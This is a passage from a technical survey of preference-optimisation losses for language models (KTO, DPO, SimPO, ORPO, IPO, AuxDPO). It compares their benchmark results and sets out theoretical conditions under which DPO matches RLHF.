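Here r_θ is the log-ratio times a scaling factor, Q is the set of answers that fixes the reference point, v is a function that never decreases, a is a non-zero coefficient and C is a constant. DPO fits this form if v is log σ and the rejected answer alone sets the reference point. The PPO loss also fits, but SLiC-HF and conditional fine-tuning do not. Conditional fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good and bad answers after different control tokens.

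The team tested whether being a human-aware loss matters by training seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with all four methods and having GPT-4 compare their answers with the ones used for fine-tuning. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Two methods of each kind are too few to show that the human-aware losses' shared form caused the difference.

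The PPO baseline was an offline version with no reward model. It gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and matched DPO on all models except the largest. If such crude rewards could nearly match DPO, a better loss for single ratings might close the remaining gap.

### What happens to badly misjudged examples

KTO and DPO differ most in how they treat examples that the policy gets badly wrong. KTO weights each example's update in proportion to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is β(h − z₀). DPO's weight depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives both weights for a good answer whose implicit reward is below, equal to or above a comparison point. That point is βz₀ in KTO and the rejected answer's implicit reward in DPO.

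| Good answer's lead | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in KTO | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Weight in DPO | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

DPO and KTO both stop learning from examples that the policy already handles well. DPO learns most from the examples the policy handles worst, while KTO nearly ignores them. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient approaches zero as its log-ratio moves far from z₀ in either direction, if the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

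This helps when a label is wrong. Suppose an annotator clicks thumbs-up on a false answer by mistake, and hundreds of correctly labelled examples teach the policy to avoid such answers. The mislabelled answer's log-ratio falls far below z₀, and the example soon has almost no effect. DPO would give it more weight as training went on. But every log-ratio is zero in a new policy, so every example starts with the maximum weight, and KTO can discount an error only after other data have contradicted it.

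The same property causes underfitting when a difficult example has the right label. A rare kind of request may need an answer that conflicts with most of the data, and KTO may learn little from the examples that show it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. They expect DPO to work better on preference data with little noise or contradiction, and KTO to work better on noisy data.

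### When people disagree

Their theorem on contradictory preferences concerns a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. A share p of people, more than half, prefer A, and the rest prefer B. If

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)$$

then the best policy under DPO gives the minority's answer the higher probability. This follows from the same formula for the optimal odds that showed how a poor reference model can outweigh human preference. KTO's update, by contrast, raises the probability of A relative to B, provided that λ_D equals λ_U and z₀ stays fixed during the update.

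For example, suppose that 70% of people prefer A, β is 0.5 and the reference model answers A 10% of the time. The best policy under DPO answers A 38% of the time. With both λs equal to 1, the total KTO loss for this prompt is

$$1-(2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_A)-\sigma(u_B)\big]$$

where u is again β(h − z₀). The loss always falls as A becomes more probable.

The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates, which makes the two methods look more different than they are. DPO also raises A's probability, from 10% to 38%, and then stops because the implicit rewards match the 70-to-30 split. With z₀ fixed, KTO's loss is instead lowest when the policy always answers A, whether A's majority is 51% or 99%. This is better than DPO's result if the minority's labels are mistakes, but worse if they reflect a real difference in taste. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding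 with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

They also prove that raising the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally changes the answers' values in the prospect-theory sense, but makes no difference to DPO. Single ratings can show whether two answers were both good or both bad, which a comparison cannot. The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed. If it rose with the rewards, the values would not change.

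### The original experiments

Most of the experiments used existing preference datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They call the assumption behind these labels naive, because a rejected answer may still be good.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO on the seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without fine-tuning produced much longer answers and sometimes made up whole conversations, while KTO kept answers at about their original length. On the two largest Llama models, KTO did as well without fine-tuning as with it.

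The largest gains appeared in a separate test on the fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B from which the chat model Zephyr was made. Each method was used to train the model for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
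| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ always zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, value function log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

KTO did not win everywhere. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5.

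Removing the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on each reasoning test. Replacing the value function with log σ, which DPO uses, lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points and left KTO with almost the same scores as DPO on all three tests. This suggests that KTO's lead here came mostly from its value function flattening for misjudged examples, and little from splitting the pairs. Performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed when the value function was a straight line, which gives every example the same weight throughout training. The unlikelihood loss that ruined summaries in the first DPO experiments also weights examples equally.

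To test KTO without paired data, the team trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the human-written ones 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so these differences are not significant. Human judges found a larger gap between KTO and DPO. They preferred KTO's answers to the human-written ones in 73% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62%, a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

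In another test, the team discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to 13.3 to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. This was an easy comparison, since preference training had given models of that size almost no gain over fine-tuning alone.

All these runs used DPO's usual learning rate. The team later found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times that rate, and recommends 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about 8 billion parameters, compared with DPO's usual 5 × 10⁻⁷. KTO was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. If the rate is too high, desirable answers lose probability along with undesirable ones. The paper reports KTO's results at the higher rate on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, but does not report DPO results alongside them.

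### Whether KTO's advantage held

*Insights into Alignment* (2024), an early independent evaluation, compared KTO with DPO and two other losses on reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and question answering. KTO consistently performed best, in line with the original paper's results, but later comparisons are less favourable to it.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned DPO and KTO separately on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. DPO scored higher than KTO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 for all four. KTO's advantage on GSM8K reappeared in the model that followed the Zephyr recipe. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs of the models' own solutions to GSM8K problems.

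| Comparison | Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B (Zephyr recipe) | GSM8K | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Same model | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 33.1 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 3B | GSM8K | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 80.2 |

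The 3B scores are low mainly because the models put their answers in the wrong format. A software fault had made repeated runs identical. After fixing it, Li reran only the 1.5B and 3B models, so there is no estimate of how much the 7B gap of 3.7 points would vary by chance.

Neither study trained KTO at the learning rate its inventors recommend. Meng and colleagues searched only up to 10⁻⁶, and Li used 10⁻⁶ for every method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used an even lower rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for both KTO and DPO. KTO might do better with proper tuning, but these results do not support a general advantage over DPO on paired data. KTO's clearest benefit is that it can learn from single ratings, which DPO cannot use.

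*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used data of that kind, with 6,973 answers to factual questions from Qwen3-8B. An answer was a positive example if the model was right only with its reasoning mode on, and a negative example if it was right only with the mode off. On one set of questions, KTO raised the model's accuracy from 34.1% to 35.5%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 34.4%. But on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, KTO reached 8.5% and supervised fine-tuning reached 10.9%, so learning from single ratings did not reliably improve on supervised fine-tuning.

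### SimPO: no reference model

KTO changes the data that the loss needs. Other variants keep the pairs and remove parts of the machinery. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The reward is β times the average log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The weight on a pair falls below one half only when the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by more than a margin γ. Here β only scales the reward and is usually between 2 and 2.5.

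Meng and colleagues removed the reference model for two reasons. It takes up memory and computation, and it plays no part when the trained model writes an answer, so DPO optimises a different quantity from the one that guides generation. The reference model does partly offset the lower total log-probability of long answers, but averaging over tokens replaces this effect. If a policy gives every token a probability of 0.8, the average log-probability is −0.22 for an answer of any length. When the team used totals instead of averages, the Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

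SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory, though DPO can match the memory saving by precomputing the reference probabilities. SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points across the four models. Raising γ kept increasing the share of unseen pairs that the reward ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell, so better ranking did not always mean better writing. SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model and relies instead on a low learning rate and varied data. Meng and colleagues warn that it could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

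### ORPO: no separate fine-tuning stage

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed both the reference model and the separate fine-tuning stage. They had noticed a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, the rejected answers became more probable as well, because both kinds of answer have much of their style and subject matter in common. They therefore added a mild penalty for rejected answers to the fine-tuning itself:

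$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)-c\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}=\frac{P}{1-P}$$

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss (the NLL term). If P is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the other, the odds are 4 and 1.5, and the penalty is 0.32 before multiplying by c.

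After one stage of ORPO training on UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 11.0% of Zephyr, which had gone through fine-tuning and DPO. Some of the paper's DPO baselines were very weak. For example, the team could not evaluate the output of its Llama 2 model trained with DPO.

Later work suggests that the separate fine-tuning stage is worth keeping. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B using ORPO with and without that stage. The one-stage version scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning first and then applying only the odds-ratio part of the loss raised the score to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

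### How much the choice of loss matters

Much of each new loss's reported advantage over DPO disappears when researchers tune every method with equal care. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), the best settings for DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO scored within 0.05 points of one another on average. SimPO and length-normalised DPO did better than standard DPO across the whole range of settings, so a developer with little time for tuning might still prefer them.

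Li compared DPO with 19 other losses on the 1.5B model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points, which shows that the test could have missed moderate differences. Only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points below DPO, yet it scored highest of all on the 7B model. Li lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, about a twentieth of what its inventors recommend, so the 1.5B result may be a poor guide to SimPO's best performance.

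Gorbatovski and colleagues searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight models won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. On general instructions with Llama 3.1 8B, losses that compare the two answers in a pair, including DPO, SimPO and ORPO, still did better than losses that score each answer separately. The first group scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and the second scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The same was true of Mistral 7B, but the results for a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

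Their explanation is that scoring answers separately also trains the model to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt together. Those shifts don't change the ranking, but they take up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs.

KTO also scores answers separately, but it was not one of the eight methods tested. APO-Zero was, and its loss is the same as KTO's on paired data when z₀ is zero and the λs are equal. It scored 17.3% on Arena-Hard against DPO's 19.0%, with overlapping margins of error, and 92.6% on summaries against DPO's 91.2%. The learning-rate search again stopped at 10⁻⁶. The models were also fine-tuned on a different dataset, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO needs its estimate of z₀ in that case.

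## Mathematical results: when DPO matches RLHF and when it does not

The theorem that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum rests on idealised assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers ("a general non-parametric policy class") and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Recovering the RLHF optimum from a dataset also requires enough labels for each comparison that the share preferring each answer matches the share in the population. The comparisons must also cover the relevant answers and link them to one another.

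Suppose a share p of people prefer one answer to another, and the policy's implicit rewards for the two differ by m. With many labels, the average DPO loss on this comparison is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. Under Bradley-Terry, this means that m equals the true difference in reward. If the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, these differences determine the whole policy, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

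The Bradley-Terry assumption accounts for little of the difference between DPO and RLHF, since the reward model in RLHF normally relies on it too. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are then all equal. Both methods would predict that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, and would leave the policy the same as the reference model. The other three assumptions can make DPO and RLHF produce different policies.

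### Too few labels

Public preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so 100% of the labels for a pair favour the chosen answer, even if only 60% of people would agree with the annotator. The loss on the pair is then −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimises it. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy achieves any given loss, but at every β the loss is lowest when the policy never gives the rejected answer.

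Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this problem to the way RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. They wrote a general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from whatever produced the dataset's answers, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this is the RLHF objective. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so going from 98% to 99% agreement adds about as much as going from 50% to 67%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite KL penalty can outweigh them.

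Collecting a few more labels only partly solves the problem. If 80% of people prefer A, two annotators will still agree 68% of the time, and five will all agree 33% of the time.

RLHF trains its reward model on the same loss, so in principle it has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because reward models underfit their data. An underfitted reward model gives finite scores even to pairs with unanimous labels, and the KL penalty can still balance a finite score. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

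Their own method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p, so that certainty is worth only slightly more than near-certainty. With h for an answer's log-ratio, as in KTO, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The IPO loss pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2τ) from both sides. Tang (2024) plots the DPO and IPO losses against this gap. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while the IPO loss rises once the gap passes its target. When people disagree about a pair of answers and the data contain labels in both directions, the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of (p − ½)/τ. The table compares the two methods with β and τ both at 0.1.

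| Share of labels for the preferred answer | Best gap in DPO | Best gap in IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO restores the restraining effect of the KL penalty, but it cannot recover information missing from the labels. With one label per pair, its target gap is 5 whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed with the label. IPO prevents this kind of overfitting, but it is still not equivalent to RLHF because its optimum is different.

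Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved performance guarantees for IPO and showed that it beat DPO on small illustrative problems. Results with language models are less clear. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with both methods. IPO scored 20.4% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO.

### Missing answers

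Unlimited labels do not help with answers that nobody compared. In the earlier example, A had a reward of 1, B and C had rewards of 0, and β was 0.5. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of comparisons between A and B, 73% favouring A, but none involving C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
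| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.960 | −0.48 |

The last two policies both make A about three times as probable as B, so their DPO losses are identical apart from rounding. Yet in the last policy A, the best answer, has fallen from 20% to 3%, and nearly all the probability has gone to C. This policy is much worse under the RLHF objective than no training. The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between A and B, so C can take any share of the probability.

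Comparing C with either A or B would fix this. In general, the comparisons for each prompt must link all possible answers, directly or through other answers. Yang and colleagues state this as a condition for extending results about pairs to the whole policy. No real dataset comes close to meeting it, since a typical prompt has two answers in the data out of perhaps 10^470 possible ones. The probabilities of all the others depend on how the neural network generalises.

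A separate reward model has the same problem, because it has no data on C either. If it wrongly gave C a reward of 2, the optimal RLHF policy would answer C 89% of the time. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that RLHF nonetheless places weaker requirements on the data than DPO does, and that this advantage comes partly from sampling responses during training.

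They assume that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model, and they measure coverage by a constant K:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le K$$

The constant matters because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If no answer is more than K times as probable under the new policy, then the average error on the policy's answers is at most K times the average error on the reference model's answers:

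$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}]\le K\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\text{error}]$$

Global coverage requires one K that works for every possible policy, including a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely answer. With 10^470 possible answers, K would have to be at least 10^470. A language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so it technically satisfies the condition, but a bound that large guarantees nothing. Local coverage requires a moderate K only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model.

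Song and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimum, while online RLHF needs only local coverage. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee on the RLHF objective. An earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues relied on unanimous preferences, which also produce infinite margins. Song and colleagues' result holds even with bounded rewards, so answers missing from the data are enough to make DPO fail.

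Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, which the reference model gives once in a million attempts. A dataset sampled from that model will almost certainly not contain D. A policy trained with DPO could learn the right ratios among A, B and C and still give D 95% of the time, without any effect on the DPO loss. This policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 13, so the RLHF objective would subtract a penalty of 6.5. Even if a faulty reward model gave D a reward of 3, three times A's, the optimal RLHF policy would give D only about 0.02% of the time.

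That protection depends on β. At β = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy under the same faulty reward would give D more than 99.9% of the time. Local coverage is therefore a substantial assumption too. Song and colleagues point out that limiting the KL divergence does not by itself keep K small. With a divergence of 1, an answer that the policy gives 10% of the time could be up to 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model.

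Sampling helps because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers. A fixed set of answers from the reference model can only estimate the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π). In the example with D, that divergence would reflect how much probability A, B and C had lost, but not whether it had gone to a reasonable answer or to nonsense. If developers sample from the policy, 19 of every 20 answers will be D, each with a log-ratio of nearly 14. They can detect this from the two models' probabilities, without human judgements.

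Song and colleagues turned this into Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and estimates the KL penalty from fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence than DPO, and it also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks. It needs no reward model or value model, but it requires some of the slow generation that DPO avoids.

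Moving probability to unseen answers is sometimes desirable. If both answers in a pair are poor, a good policy should give both less often and produce something better. Song and colleagues show that DPO can find a better unseen answer when the model's parameters link that answer to those in the data. Without such links, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a worse one.

### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

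A language model has far more possible answers than parameters, so it cannot set each answer's probability separately, and making one answer more likely affects others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this constraint can make DPO fail even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, good coverage and perfect optimisation.

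Their argument is geometric. Think of the true rewards of all possible answers as a single point in a space with one dimension per answer. Every setting of the model's parameters also gives a point in this space, made up of its implicit rewards. Together these points form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the true rewards lie on the surface, DPO finds them. Otherwise, it settles on the point of the surface that best predicts the labels, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data:

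$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_{ij}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{ij}\big)$$

Here n_ij is the number of times annotators compared answers i and j, p* is the true preference probability, and p^θ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The result of fitting such a model can depend heavily on which data were collected.

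The example has three answers, called P, Q and R here, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has probability one third. This policy can make P more likely only by making Q less likely. Its implicit rewards for P and R differ by βθ, and the true difference is 1, so comparisons between P and R push βθ towards 1. Comparisons between P and Q push it towards −0.5, and those between Q and R towards −2, so no value of βθ matches all three true differences.

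| Policy at β = 5 | P | Q | R | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between P and R | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| Best policy of this form under RLHF | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.04 |

When most comparisons are between P and R, DPO correctly learns that P is better than R. In doing so, it lowers the probability of Q, the best answer, and the average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this because it accounts for how each change affects all the answers the policy gives.

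The reference model covers all three answers equally well, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the optimum. Song and colleagues had called it both necessary and sufficient. The two results are consistent if coverage is sufficient only when the policy can also represent the true preferences.

The failure in this example requires unbalanced data. If annotators compared random pairs of answers from the reference model, each kind of comparison would be equally common, and DPO would come close to the RLHF result. Public datasets of other models' answers lack this balance, so the problem matters most for off-policy training.

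Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds a number to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset and trains these numbers along with the policy. The numbers may vary only in ways that would not change RLHF's best policy, at least when the policy stays close to the reference model. In the example, P and Q must therefore receive the same adjustment. Adding 1.5 to both, with βθ = −0.5, reproduces all three true reward differences exactly. AuxDPO therefore reaches nearly the same policy as RLHF, regardless of how often each pair appears. Developers discard the extra numbers after training.

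When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO did much better than DPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

It is less clear that the theory explains this gain. The general analysis covers only small movements from the reference model and assumes a large β to justify this, but developers often use a β of about 0.1. Also, UltraFeedback has about 120,000 answers and the model has 8 billion parameters, so probably only adjustments of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the team enforces the constraint only loosely, one batch at a time, and takes steps to keep the adjustments from vanishing. The adjustments may therefore help for another reason, such as letting the policy learn less from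 pairs that conflict with the rest of the data.

### Must the RLHF optimum rank the pairs correctly?

Yang and colleagues make a different claim. They state that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. For a true reward difference Δr, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

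As the formula for the optimal odds showed, a poor reference model violates this condition. The question is whether DPO and RLHF are still equivalent when it does.

DPO's derivation doesn't support this claim. It replaces a difference in rewards with a difference in log-ratios, which works whichever answer the optimal policy favours. Yang and colleagues accept this in their appendix. They argue instead that DPO and RLHF differ in the loss, because DPO always pushes the margin towards infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value.

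In their proof, they start from the RLHF optimum, raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour the preferred answer. Under Bradley-Terry, some labels favour the other answer, and the loss on those labels rises. The step also doesn't depend on the condition being broken. The same change would lower the loss on any pair whose labels all favour one answer, including pairs that the RLHF optimum ranks correctly. In the other half of the proof, where they argue that the methods agree when the condition holds, they rely on labels in Bradley-Terry proportions.

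At β = 0.5, the condition fails for the poorer reference model from the earlier example, which gave A a probability of 0.05 and B 0.50, because the RLHF optimum still makes A less probable than B.

| Difference in implicit reward, A minus B | Policy's odds of A over B | DPO loss, 73% of labels for A | DPO loss, all labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
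| 2 | 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 298 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

With 73% of the labels for A, the loss is lowest at a difference of 1, which is the RLHF optimum. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A better reference model would change only the odds column, so one-sided labels would cause the same divergence even when the condition holds. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the two methods to agree. They differ here because there are too few labels, a problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already identified.

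Much of the paper's practical concern still holds despite this objection. Real datasets mostly have one-sided labels, so the divergence does occur, though for a different reason than the paper gives. A policy can also lower its DPO loss while still favouring the rejected answer, but RLHF has the same flaw when labels are plentiful. With one-sided labels, DPO eventually ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one unless training stops first.

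Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average value of Δr/β was 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02, so people would prefer the better answer only 50.5% of the time. A more realistic difference of 1 would shift the log-odds by 10, but violations would still be common because the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47.

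They also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, either with DPO or with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which requires the implicit reward of the preferred answer to exceed that of the rejected answer by an extra margin. DPO scored 15.5% to 17.2% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, and CPO scored 24.3% to 27.6%. This is good evidence that an added margin helps when the reference model is poor. The experiment included no RLHF model, so it does not test whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

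### What proofs can show about trained networks

Two policies can have the same DPO loss even though one answers A 65% of the time and the other 3% of the time, so a low loss on the training pairs does not guarantee a good policy. But this counterexample does not show how often training ends at the bad policy. Gopalan and colleagues raise the same point against the coverage result, noting that Song and colleagues proved a harmful reward function exists but that it is unclear whether DPO would actually produce it.

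Most of these theorems describe the policy that minimises the loss, but developers usually stop training well before reaching it. DPO starts at the reference model and takes small steps, often with only one to three passes through the data. This keeps the policy fairly close to that model even where the loss would allow it to move much further. Shared parameters also partly make up for the lack of repeated labels. If a thousand similar prompts have one label each and the labels conflict, the network may learn a finite preference that reflects the overall split. A large network can instead memorise the individual labels, and none of these proofs determines which will happen.

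The guarantees for RLHF are similarly idealised, because they assume that the reward model is accurate on the reference model's answers and that training finds the best policy for that reward. PPO did not find the best policy in the original sentiment experiment, even when it had the true reward function. A theoretical advantage can therefore disappear in practice if the optimiser is weak or poorly tuned.

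Developers also cannot check the coverage conditions directly, because K depends on the largest probability ratio among all possible answers. But they can sample a few thousand answers from the trained policy and measure the average log-ratio to the reference model. This estimates the KL divergence that RLHF penalises, and a large value would be a warning sign that DPO has moved the policy towards answers that its training data did not cover.

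## Measured ranking accuracy: do tuned models find preferred answers more probable?

Training usually stops well short of the policies these theorems describe, so the only way to know how closely a finished model matches its preference data is to measure it. Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Tuned models from 2023 and early 2024 scored below 60% on most public datasets and hardly differed from models with no preference training.

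### Two ways to score a pair

Ranking accuracy compares the policy's own probabilities, while reward accuracy compares implicit rewards. The two can disagree about the same pair:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 | rejected |
| Log-probability, trained policy | −115 | −105 | rejected |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | preferred |

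Here the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but not for ranking accuracy, because the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one.

Such disagreements are common. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding by Meng and colleagues that, after DPO, the implicit reward and the policy's probabilities rank the answers the same way in only about half of pairs. The appropriate measure depends on the purpose. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a way of predicting preferences, so it defines accuracy by the sign of the difference in DPO's scores. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a model's answers come from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

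### Released models before and after preference training

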